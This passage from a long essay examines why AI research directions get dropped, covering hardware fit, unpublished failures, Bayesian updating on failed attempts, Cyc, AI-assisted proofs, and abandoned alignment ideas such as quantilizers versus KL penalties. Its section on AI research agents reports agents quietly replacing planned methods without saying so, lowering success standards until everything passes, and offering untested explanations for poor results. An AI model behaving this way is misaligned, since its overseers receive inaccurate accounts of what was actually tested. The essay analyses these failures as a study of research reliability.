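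The difficulty of switching doesn't explain why every neglected idea is neglected. In biological neurons, the branches that receive signals transform them before the cell adds them up, a step that artificial neurons leave out. Few people have adopted this step, though Fishman and Hancox-Li say that adding it would often take a change to one line of code. They attribute this to a lack of interest in biological realism, but the change may also not help much.

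They conclude that the only way to know whether an alternative would work better is to invest similar time and energy in it. That standard of proof is too demanding, because nobody can put as much effort into every alternative as the world has put into neural networks. Applying the dominant approach's improvements to an alternative takes far less effort and can settle part of the question.

### The Bitter Lesson

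An advocate of the dominant method can reply that running well on real machines is part of being a good method. This argument draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning, looks back over 70 years of AI and finds that general methods that use growing computation have won by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same pattern occurred in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that needed much more calculation beat programs built around knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

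Sutton argues that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so a method that can use more of it will eventually overtake one that can't. On this view, a method that can't exploit the available chips lacks the property that matters most, so its failure isn't bad luck. Computer Architecture Today states the objection bluntly, saying that deep learning "won fair and square", and adds that a shared platform lets ideas compete on more equal terms. This is right for a company deciding what to train next year, because it has no use for a model that would only be excellent on a chip nobody sells.

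This reasoning is less convincing about what could work in the long run, because it assumes that hardware will stay as it is. Sutton's argument concerns the amount of computation, but the price of computation also depends on the kind. Matrix multiplication is especially cheap because companies design chips for it. Even the chess victory he cites used what he calls "special hardware and software". In 2000, the same reasoning would have counted against neural networks, which ran badly on the CPUs of the time. They became more competitive when researchers moved them to GPUs, although their central idea stayed the same.

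AlexNet's success on GPUs was partly luck, but nobody had designed GPUs to favor neural networks. Today's AI chips are built around matrix multiplication, so a win on them over a method that needs other operations is weaker evidence of merit than AlexNet's win was.

Researchers have some influence over future hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before it is widely available, which also helps create a market for it. Hooker is less hopeful, and warns that unconventional research directions become more expensive to pursue as chips become more specialized. If so, a rival direction may stay at a disadvantage for a long time even if its central claim is true. That is a good reason not to count slow progress heavily against it, but it also means that pursuing it will be more expensive.

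### A practical test

The way to separate the method from the machine is to compare results both per operation and per unit of time. In this invented example, both methods run on a chip that can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second:

| | Baseline | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to reach the target score | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 1 × 10¹⁸ |
| Share of the chip's top speed achieved | 40% | 5% |
| Time needed | 7,500 seconds | 20,000 seconds |

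The rival takes 2.7 times as long as the baseline, although it needs only a third as many operations. It would match the baseline's speed if better software raised its share of the chip's top speed from 5% to 13.3%, so its slowness is a poor reason to drop it. If the rival needed 6 × 10¹⁸ operations instead, it would take twice as long as the baseline even if it also ran at 40% of the chip's top speed, and poor software could not fully explain its slowness.

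Operation counts leave out the time that any chip takes to move data. MiniMax's sparse attention, for example, cut computation by much more than it cut running time. A method that reduces arithmetic by reading from scattered places in memory may never be as fast as its operation count suggests.

The next step is to estimate the engineering work needed for parity. A 2.7-fold speedup is a little more than the 2.2-fold gain in training speed that Nair and Jiang achieved as a team of two. It helps to list the missing kernels and check whether an automatic tool can write them and whether the existing code is correct. If the rival can't run well on any existing chip, even with the best software, the estimate has to include designing and manufacturing a new one, which is a job for a company or a government.

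Another useful check is what happened to similar ideas once someone wrote suitable software. Linear attention came back at a much larger scale as its tools improved, so early complaints about its speed were a poor guide to its prospects. Capsules have not come back, although faster code for them has existed since 2018. Levi and van der Wilk say computer vision has largely forgotten them.

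## Finding unpublished failures and measuring neglect

There is a public record of work on capsule networks, including many attempts and a careful diagnosis of what went wrong. Other directions have a founding paper and little else, though people may have tried them, failed and never written about it.

Suppose each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being published. After ten failures, the chance that no paper exists is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It takes about 45 failures for that chance to fall to 10%. If researchers published a third of their failures, the chance of having no paper after ten would be less than 2%. So a lack of papers is good evidence of neglect only in fields where researchers often publish their failures.

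### How often researchers publish failures

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, collects figures from other sciences. In one set of government-funded experiments, about two-thirds of the null results were never written up. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the outcome. That difference may be partly because psychologists save their riskier ideas for registered reports.

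One subfield of machine learning uses neural networks to try to solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical methods do. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found 82 papers that compared the two on speed. The neural networks won in 76 and lost in 4. But 60 of those 76 papers used a weak baseline. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven, so some failures have been published as successes.

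They also compared the 76 winners with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method that specialists know to be much slower than standard solvers at this task. Relative speed appeared in 80% of the winners' abstracts and 8% of the others. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a paper could count as a winner only if it compared speeds somewhere. Only 7 of the 60 papers did so, and 5 of those gave the result in the abstract. It is more telling that the other 53 never compared their speed with a standard solver's, although speed is the main advantage such methods could offer.

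Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish failures of new methods from newly discovered weaknesses in established ones, and argue that journals and conferences publish the second kind more often. More people want to read that a famous method breaks down than that an unknown one did not work. Most dropped research directions never became famous, so anyone investigating them is less likely to find published reports of their failures.

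Venues for negative results show the same pattern. In natural language processing (NLP), the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP (2025) received 25 submissions and accepted 16. Most of the titles concern tests of popular methods, such as whether language models can extract biomedical information without being shown examples. An online archive lists only 118 items for the workshop from 2020 to 2025, while ACL, the field's leading conference, accepted 4,547 papers in 2025 alone (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*). For the October 2026 workshop, the organizers also invited preliminary results from non-mainstream approaches, which would be more useful for telling whether a neglected direction has been tested.

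The machine learning workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better also specializes in failures. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that in 2025 the workshop accepted a paper written by an AI system. The system's ideas for the workshop were mostly about why past methods had not worked well. Systems like this could make failures much easier to write up, though someone would still have to check the result.

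Published failures need the same checks as published successes. *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026) describes a detector for faked videos that at first seemed to perform poorly. The deficit disappeared when the researchers changed how they trained it. But with matched training, the distinctive part of the design brought no detectable gain.

### What companies keep private

Companies have extra reasons not to publish failures. Minsky said in *Why we should publish failures in AI research* (2011) that by publishing a failure "you might lose the company that's paying for your research". A published failure also saves competitors the cost of repeating it.

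Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, list reasons why technology companies have published so much. Publishing attracts talented staff, and rivals can't do much with a technique without the company's data and computers. The largest companies also used to work in adjacent markets and competed little, though this reason is weaker now that several of them sell rival chatbots. Companies can also object to unwelcome findings. Klinger and colleagues recount that Google opposed the publication of a paper on the ethical risks of large language models, and that the dispute ended with Google dismissing two of its leading ethics researchers.

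Outsiders can't count the results a company withholds, but the missing results are probably a more serious problem for large trials than for small ones. Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so outsiders may never see the failures that would be most informative about an idea at full size. Companies also often disclose only part of a result. MiniMax, for example, said that its linear hybrid was worse at multi-step reasoning but published no scores. If a search finds no large trial of an idea, the accurate entry is "no public large trial", which is a weaker claim than "untried".

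### A search procedure

The search should begin with a list of every name the idea has had. Klinger and colleagues found that the category for neural and evolutionary computing on arXiv, a preprint server, declined in the 2010s as neural networks were taking over the field. They attribute this to researchers developing many of the new techniques in computer vision and language, which have their own categories. Someone who tracked only the old label would have concluded that neural network research was declining.

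The next step is to follow people and citations. McGreivy and Hakim listed 258 authors, went through their publications, and then checked everything that cited two key articles. This gave them 358 candidates, of which 82 qualified. Keyword searches turned up nothing new.

After that, it is worth looking in places that ordinary literature reviews skip:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What it can't |
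|---|---|---|
| Doctoral theses | Failed attempts in detail, because students have to account for years of work | Projects whose students switched topic or left; anything that needed a large budget |
| Technical reports and company blogs | Large trials and the practical reasons for stopping | Results that would help a competitor |
| Abandoned code | Bugs, the settings someone used, the date of the last change | Why the work stopped, or the scores of runs that nobody saved |
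| Workshop papers | Early and negative results | Whether anyone later fixed the problem |
| Former participants | Attempts that nobody wrote up, and the names of others who tried | Reliable dates and figures |

These sources are most useful in combination, as when papers from the 1960s supported Widrow's memory of why the group had stopped.

Lee suggests sorting failures into three types: the method was flawed, a sound experiment found no effect, or nobody can tell which. Many attempts found in old theses and code will probably belong to the third type, because the people who could have explained them have moved on.

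The method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed also works for failed attempts. Suppose a search of theses finds 12 attempts, interviews with former participants find 10, and 4 attempts appear in both. The interviews found a third of the attempts in the theses. If they also found a third of all attempts, the total is about 30. The two searches found 18 different attempts between them, so about 12 are still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent, but well-known attempts are likely to appear in both, which makes it too low.

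### Five measures of neglect

The same search provides most of what is needed to measure how neglected a direction is:

- **Researchers**, counted as full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time count as one.
- **Money** spent per year, including salaries and compute.
- **Share of papers** in the field.
- **Date of the last serious attempt**, meaning one that could have changed a well-informed person's mind.
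- **Largest run**, compared with the mainstream's largest. Multiplying parameters by training tokens gives a rough figure. If a direction's largest model had 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens, and the mainstream's had 100 billion and 10 trillion, the mainstream's run was 5 million times as large.

Headcounts are hard to find. For AI safety, the best-known source is the Shallow review series, which lists research agendas with estimates of their staff and funding. In the 2023 edition, lead author Gavin complains that the field has "nearly no ratchet" to retain what it learns, and no common knowledge of what people have abandoned and why, or of which ideas are old ones renamed.

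The 2023 estimates range from one person on the smallest agenda to about 1,000 on the standard methods for training models to behave well. Attempts to reconstruct everything a network computes had about 80 people. Many entries have only a question mark, and Gavin warns that the list probably contains more than ten errors. Dividing funding by the number of people is a useful check on the estimates. Evaluations of what models can do had about $20 million for roughly 63 people, or over $300,000 each. One theoretical group had $145,000 for 10 people, or $14,500 each, so either most of them were part-time or the list missed some of their funding.

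The review also can't fill the gap it describes, because Gavin included an agenda only if at least one person had recently worked on it, which excludes any that everyone had abandoned. It also leaves out secret work and work by most academics who don't describe their research as alignment. Comparing editions would help, since an agenda that disappears from one edition to the next is a good candidate for a search.

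Paper counts are easier to get, but there are several ways to misread them. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 2,445 papers at five leading conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. A topic that produced the same number of papers in both years would have lost 88% of its share, even if no researchers had left it. Papers on language models accounted for only about a fifth of the growth, increasing from fewer than 340 in each year before 2023 to 3,720 in 2025.

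A topic can also seem to shrink because its researchers publish elsewhere. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that NLP researchers published about 80% of their papers at NLP venues until 2020 but only 63% in 2025. Most of the rest went to general machine learning conferences. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found that two older directions, fuzzy logic and expert systems, appear more in journals, so counting only conference papers would exaggerate their decline.

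Whether a topic appears to be growing or declining can depend on how it is defined. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) divides the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 by the number in 2019–2021, and lists graph learning among the five topics that declined most. But Khanbayov and Kurban found steady growth in graph neural networks, which are a large part of graph learning. The two studies used different sets of papers and defined their topics differently, so it is worth checking a second count before calling a direction neglected.

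### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure neglect across the whole field. They took 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020 and picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary. A program then grouped words that tend to appear together, which gave about 560 usable topics. They measured the diversity of these topics in three ways:

- **Balance** is how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares. Four equal topics give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one topic has 70% and the others 10% each, the sum is 0.52, which means less diversity.
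- **Weitzman diversity** adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores their size, so a tiny topic counts as much as a huge one.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** uses both. For every pair of topics, it multiplies their two shares by the distance between them, then adds up the results.

Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly leveled off earlier. Other ways of choosing papers and topics gave similar results, though some showed a decline. These results are better evidence of a plateau than of a narrowing. Klinger and colleagues say only that diversity has stagnated and "perhaps even started to decline".

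They also found that papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics and received more citations, averaging 26.5 compared with 13.6 for other papers. The evidence for a narrower range is weaker at the level of individual organizations. When they compared 188 companies, universities and other institutions, only 5 of their 18 estimates of the difference were clearly distinguishable from zero. Some of the institutions with the narrowest range of topics were leading American universities, including MIT and Stanford.

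Newer studies suggest that AI research is narrowing, but they don't settle the question. Zhou and colleagues sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, which became more equal in size until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. Klinger and colleagues saw diversity increase in the same years that these topics were becoming less equal. The results may conflict because the studies used different papers. Zhou and colleagues used established journals and conferences, while 94% of the AI preprints in Klinger and colleagues' study date from after 2012. Some of the early rise in diversity may reflect more kinds of AI researchers starting to post preprints.

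Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much pairs of papers differ in wording. From 2015 to 2025, the average difference fell almost in a straight line in computer science but hardly changed in mathematics or physics. They attribute the fall to computer scientists converging on deep learning and generative AI. But the result covers all of computer science, so it doesn't show that AI research became less varied. If AI grew from 20% to 60% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 4% to 36%. The average pair would then be more alike even if AI research stayed as diverse as before.

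None of these measures shows whether the topics that declined deserved to decline. Klinger and colleagues concede that some diversity may come from inertia, or from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods.

### What a low headcount means

There are at least three possible explanations for why few people work on a research direction. Specialists may have examined the idea and rejected it for good reasons, they may think it promising but lack the resources for a proper attempt, or they may never have considered it. People who want to revive a direction often infer from the small number of researchers that easy discoveries remain, but only some of these explanations support that inference.

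| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Informed rejection | Several groups tried the idea and independently give the same technical reason for stopping | Critics can't name an attempt, or all cite the same small one |
| High entry cost | Researchers want to try it but lack chips, data or software, and existing attempts are small | The cost has fallen and nobody has come back |
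| Oversight | Specialists who hear the idea for the first time find it plausible and know of no attempt | Specialists recognize it at once and can explain what went wrong |

Paper counts can't replace this kind of evidence. Khanbayov and Kurban tried to predict which topics would surge from patterns in earlier publications. Only 27% of the topics they flagged did surge, though that was twice the base rate of 13.5%. "Large language models" was a topic of only 5 ACL papers in 2022 but 447 in 2025, so a low count doesn't mean that a topic lacks merit. A high count doesn't prove merit either. The founding paper on physics-informed neural networks has more than 9,000 citations, although the method is much slower than standard solvers at the task that McGreivy and Hakim studied.

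Barriers to entry include more than equipment. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Position* that reviewers expect large models and exhaustive experiments, so small groups lack the resources to test simple ideas in a publishable form. Zhou and colleagues found that countries are more likely to develop a specialty in topics close to those they already work on, so a direction far from everyone's expertise may attract few people whatever its merits. Klinger and colleagues describe an economic model in which researchers have strong incentives to join the dominant approach even when society would gain from keeping an alternative alive. Under those incentives, researchers could all know about an idea and think it worth trying, yet still leave it to someone else.

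A useful natural experiment occurs when a research direction becomes easier to pursue. Better software helped bring companies back to linear attention but did not revive capsule networks, which suggests that practical difficulty was the main obstacle only for linear attention.

Where costs haven't changed, the best option is to ask several specialists separately why they don't work on the idea and which attempts they have in mind. If they all cite the same paper, that counts as one piece of evidence, and the next step is to check whether the paper describes a fair trial. More than one explanation can also apply to the same case. In the 1960s, Widrow's group had an informed reason to stop working on multilayer networks, since it could not train them, but it had overlooked the method that would have worked.

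## How far a failed attempt should lower confidence

The verdict "tried inconclusively" covers both a student's two-day run and a company's six-month project. Both may have failed without settling the question, but the company's failure should lower confidence more. How much more depends on each attempt's power, the probability that it would succeed if the direction can work.

### The updating rule

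Suppose 1,000 directions look equally promising and 200 of them can work. Somebody makes one attempt at each, with a power of 0.8. Of the 200 attempts at directions that can work, 160 succeed and 40 fail. The other 800 attempts all fail. Directions that can work therefore account for 40 of the 840 failures, so one failure lowers the probability that a direction can work from 20% to about 5%.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the general version. Let p be the probability, before the attempt, that the direction can work, and let w be the power of the attempt.

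1. The probability that the direction can work and the attempt still fails is p(1 − w).
2. The probability that the direction can't work, so that the attempt is bound to fail, is 1 − p.
3. The total probability of failure is the sum of these, which simplifies to 1 − pw.
4. The probability that the direction can work, given the failure, is p(1 − w) / (1 − pw).

For several attempts it is easier to use odds, meaning the probability that the direction can work divided by the probability that it can't. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Each independent failure multiplies the odds by (1 − w), and dividing the final odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. These are the results starting from 20%:

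| Power of each attempt | After one failure | After five independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 | 5% | Under 0.01% |

About 31 failed attempts with power 0.05 would lower confidence as much as one with power 0.8. Counting the failures in the literature is therefore a poor way to judge a direction, even before allowing for unpublished ones.

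The rule assumes that a direction that can't work never appears to succeed, which is false when baselines are weak. If such a direction would still produce a reported success with probability f, each failure multiplies the odds by (1 − w)/(1 − f) instead. With w at 0.8 and f at 0.3, one failure lowers confidence to 6.7% rather than 4.8%. If f equals w, a failure provides no evidence.

### Failures that share a cause

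Multiplying the factors is valid only if the attempts are independent, and attempts at the same direction often aren't. Suppose every attempt needs the same ingredient, such as a training rule, and there is a 50% chance that the ingredient is available. Each attempt at a workable direction succeeds with probability 0.8 if the ingredient is available and fails otherwise, so each attempt has a power of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

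One failure lowers the probability that the direction is workable from 20% to 13%. Five independent failures of the same power would lower it to 2%. But if all five attempts depend on the same ingredient, the probability that they all fail in a workable direction is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵, or just over 0.5, so the probability that the direction is workable falls only to 11%. The five failures lower confidence about as much as 1.4 independent ones would. A thousand more would not lower it below 11%, because a missing ingredient would explain them all.

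The 1960s attempts to train multilayer networks had this structure. The groups at SRI and Stanford worked separately, but neither had a rule for training the second layer, so the second group's failure added little evidence to the first's. If people later learn that every attempt lacked the ingredient, and its absence isn't evidence about the direction itself, the probability should go back to 20%, because none of the attempts could have succeeded.

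Failed attempts can also share a cause such as faulty code that everyone downloaded, a dataset that can't reveal the effect, or a chip that runs the method slowly. If one such cause could explain five failures, they should lower confidence less than five independent failures would.

### Estimating power

Nobody can measure the power of an attempt at an unproven direction directly, but it is possible to make a rough estimate by listing what had to go right. For the invented notebook network from the first section, the figures might be:

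| Condition | First attempt | After a positive control and ten learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| The code works | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| The settings are good enough | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The network is large enough | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The benchmark can show the benefit | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Power (the product) | 0.13 | 0.31 |

Each figure assumes that the conditions above it hold. Confidence that starts at 20% falls to 18% if the first attempt fails, or to 15% if the more careful one fails. Most of the remaining doubt is about size, so size is the next thing to fix.

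Another approach is to give the same team methods that are known to work, without telling them so, and count how many they get to work. If they fail with three out of ten, their power is probably no higher than 0.7. It is likely to be lower for a new idea, because established methods come with good software and known settings.

Predictions made before the attempt are also informative. The overall chance of success, pw, can't be higher than the power, w, so a team that told its funder the project had a 60% chance of success can't say afterwards that its power was only 0.05.

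The rule is easy to abuse. An advocate who is 90% sure of a direction and assigns every failure a power of 0.05 will still be 84% sure after ten failures. Sometimes the advocate is right that all ten were hopeless, as the early multilayer attempts show. But advocates tend to leave out that, if the power was that low, another attempt like the last ten would have at most a 5% chance of succeeding, which is a poor argument for funding it. To show that they aren't just protecting the idea from evidence, advocates should be able to name what the failed attempts lacked and describe an affordable attempt whose failure would change their minds.

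Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating a power of 0.05 as if it were close to 1. The official history of the perceptron made this mistake about multilayer networks.

### Cyc: a long trial

Cyc's failure is hard to blame on a shortage of time or money. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write it down in formal logic, one statement at a time. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives two examples of Cyc's knowledge: that an apple falls if you let go of it, and that an apple is not bigger than a person.

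Lenat chose to do this by hand because of his experience with two earlier programs, AM and EURISKO. They made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, such as "if a property is rarely true, try a more general one", but after a good start both stopped finding anything new. Lenat concluded that people don't get stuck this way because they can draw analogies from a huge store of everyday knowledge. He planned to enter that knowledge by hand only until Cyc had enough to learn the rest by reading, and he expected it to eventually do experiments of its own.

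Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) puts the Cyc project's total at 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. For the first decade, Lenat had several dozen researchers at MCC, an industry research consortium, before the work moved to a new company, Cycorp. In 1986 he had estimated that Cyc would take at least 1,000 person-years and probably twice that, which is about how much labor it received.

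The forecasts were specific enough to check:

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Staff would encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 | They switched to encoding what the articles leave unsaid |
| 1990 | Cyc would know enough by 1995 to start learning on its own | It still depended on manual entry in 1995 |
| 1995 | Cyc would learn by reading and discovery within ten years | No public evidence of this appeared |
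| 2016 | Cyc was ready to go to work | Its known commercial uses relied on standard methods |

Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. Cycorp became a stable business, but by Liu's account its known products used ordinary techniques for expert systems, database integration and information retrieval, much like products from Oracle and IBM. Cyc has no results on public benchmarks, and Cycorp's secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell which part of the design failed.

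The pump theory also made a prediction that doesn't depend on a deadline. If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, each person should have been able to add it faster and faster. By 1995 the team had spent 100 person-years entering 1 million assertions in Cyc's new logical language, or 10,000 per person-year. The final totals work out at 15,000 per person-year. The real improvement was probably somewhat larger, because the first million included material re-entered from an older version, and some of the later staff time must have gone to customers. Even so, it was much smaller than we would expect from a system that teaches itself.

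Lenat's own statements conflict on how large Cyc had to be to test the approach well. Around 1989 his team thought that 1 million assertions covered 0.1% of common sense and that Cyc would need 10–50%, which implies 100 million to 500 million assertions. By 1991 Lenat's estimate was about 10 million. Cyc grew to about three times the later estimate but never came close to the earlier one. A defender could choose the higher target and call the trial too small, but Lenat kept forecasting success within a few years, which implies that he thought the trial was large enough.

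A power of about 0.6 seems reasonable for the claim that a large team can enter enough common sense by hand for a system to start learning by itself. Someone who began at 20% confidence should drop to about 9%. If they prefer a power of 0.3, because one leader with one vision ran the whole project, they should drop to 15%. The claim is close to being refuted within a stated scope, namely manual entry of tens of millions of assertions.

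Cyc's defenders mostly don't dispute this. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" but admits that he never managed to use it. In *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), an online discussion of Liu's essay, one commenter replies more substantially that nobody ever tried symbolic AI with huge amounts of data and that language models now make this easier.

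Having a language model write the assertions would be a different attempt, so Cyc's failure is only weak evidence about how it would turn out. But a model that can write down common sense already has much of what Cyc was supposed to provide. The new system would have to outperform the same model working without the logic, and Cyc's history gives little reason to expect that it would.

Cyc's failure also doesn't count against formal logic in general. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 combine language models, which search for an argument, with Lean, a strict logical language in which a program can verify every step.

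### When new tools revive old failures

Those proofs also test, on a large scale, how much evidence past failures provided. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude models at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed that had guided mathematicians for 150 years.

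A third of these problems were within reach despite decades of failure. The earlier attempts were unlikely to succeed even on a solvable problem, and they shared a limitation, since people had made all of them with roughly the same tools and limited time. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, twice saw a model solve on its first attempt a problem he had spent considerable time on.

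A failed proof is not strong evidence that the statement is false. Gwern writes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that when a published proof turns out to be flawed, the claim is usually still true.

For the Riemann proof, we can identify what the older approach lacked. In an announcement reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says the argument descends from one by Stepanov, which settled a version of the problem for a different kind of number system. Stepanov's argument counts how many times certain functions vanish at a point, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The approach worked once Alpöge and Claude found a substitute.

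The failures of the new tools need the same scrutiny. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and on October 6 published results on 372 of them, so the model produced nothing publishable on about 91%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro compute, very roughly $100 to $1,000. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that the company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve.

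That 91% may still be within the reach of AI. OpenAI's October papers on the Riemann hypothesis ruled out exceptions in only part of the region where they could lie, but the full proof arrived about six weeks later.

### How far this carries over to AI

Dropped AI directions differ from open mathematical problems in ways that make a similar wave of revivals less likely.

A conjecture counts as resolved whether it is proved or disproved, and Leech and colleagues found that 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. Similarly, if AI tools settled a third of all dropped research directions, they would show that many of those directions don't work. The mathematics count is evidence that w was low in the past, but it isn't evidence about p for any particular direction.

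The 100 problems were also a select group that mathematicians had kept writing about because they thought them worth solving. Many dropped AI directions, by contrast, get no attention because specialists considered them and found them unpromising.

How hard a result is to check also matters. A program can verify a finished proof with little computation, whereas checking a claim about a large model may require training the model. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that AI's advantage weakens the more a field relies on experiments, citing an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, instead expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI.

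Yudkowsky's category fits parts of AI research well, because a training run produces a score and small runs are cheap. The lesson from mathematics therefore applies best to directions that stalled for lack of a derivation, an algorithm or fast code. Today's models could plausibly have supplied backpropagation, for example, since finding it takes calculus and no laboratory. The lesson applies poorly where the missing ingredient was a full-size trial. MiniMax could not have learned by reasoning alone how its linear hybrid compared with full attention at 456 billion parameters. Falling costs may eventually make more of those trials affordable, but the uncertainty will remain until somebody runs them.

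### Failures reported by AI agents

AI agents now carry out many research attempts, and they tend to stop too early. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and audit the results. Over three months, the system went through thousands of rounds of work in more than ten scientific fields. One recurring fault was what the paper calls premature abandonment, where the system got a negative result from a first experiment, concluded that the idea was infeasible and stopped. Sun and colleagues point out that first experiments almost never work, and that a subtle bug is a more likely explanation than an infeasible idea.

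They observed premature abandonment while using the system but don't say how often it happened. They are also inconsistent about how hard it is to fix. In one place they say that the system can see it and that adding a second agent to check the first would fix it. In another they list it among the failures that no agent can see and no current mechanism can repair. If the first description is right, users could easily make these attempts better at detecting ideas that work.

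Other reported faults would lower the power further. In one project, the code reversed the sign of a reward, so a search program explored the worst option at every step. When asked why the results were poor, the system gave a plausible explanation based on the search method and never checked the reward values. In other cases, an agent that ran into difficulties replaced the planned method with a simpler one and didn't mention it. Such an attempt has no power for the original idea, because it didn't test that idea.

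Some agents also lowered the standard for success when a method kept failing, which in one case raised the success rate from zero to 100%. Lowering the standard raises f, the chance that a hopeless direction appears to succeed, so the system's failures and successes both become less informative.

Suppose an agent's first run has a 70% chance of containing a serious bug, and a power of 0.5 if it doesn't. The overall power is then 0.15, so a reported failure should lower confidence from 20% to about 18%. Running 100 agents doesn't necessarily help. AGON reuses the same short instructions across many projects. It can use several language models, but agents built on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes. A database with 100 reported failures of an idea may therefore contain little more evidence than a single report.

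The logs behind such an entry are more useful than the entry itself because they can show whether the agent ran a positive control, whether the code matched the plan, and how many repairs the agent tried before giving up. In one case Sun and colleagues describe, an agent kept trying to get a model running, improvising a different method each time. Then a human ordered it to read the manual, and the next attempt worked.

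## Applying the checks to dropped alignment approaches

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, even when nobody can check everything the systems do. Most alignment work today consists of training language models to behave well, testing whether they do, and examining their internal workings for signs of problems.

One list of alignment ideas that the field has more or less abandoned includes impact measures (penalties for side effects), quantilizers and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. When someone asked whether "abandoned" meant correctly abandoned or only that people seemed to have stopped, the answer was the latter. Others objected that some of the ideas were still in use under different names.

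### Quantilizers

An AI system that always picks the highest-scoring action will tend to pick actions whose scores are most inflated. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer as a way to limit this. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability.

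With q = 0.01, the quantilizer discards 99% of the probability and multiplies the rest by 100, so no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as before. If a person would take some disastrous action once in a million choices, the quantilizer takes it at most once in 10,000, however inflated its score is.

Some alignment researchers say that the field now uses quantilizers by accident, in the form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a numerical reward, developers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its original version. They use it largely because models trained without it can produce garbled text. The penalty is a constant, β, times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become.

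The aims are similar, but a limit on an average is much weaker than a limit on every action. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. Suppose a trained model has the same divergence, takes the one-in-a-million action with probability p, and otherwise behaves as before. Then:

p·ln(p / 0.000001) + (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) ≈ 4.6

This gives p ≈ 0.38. So a model with the same KL divergence could take the disastrous action 38% of the time, and would if the reward for that action were too high by about 13 times β. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if errors in the reward are sometimes extreme enough, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence and without becoming any more useful.

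Developers have also loosened the penalty. If they train in stages and measure drift only from the previous stage, the permitted changes multiply across stages. That would ruin a real quantilizer too, since three stages that each allow a 100-fold increase together allow a million-fold increase. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, omits the penalty.

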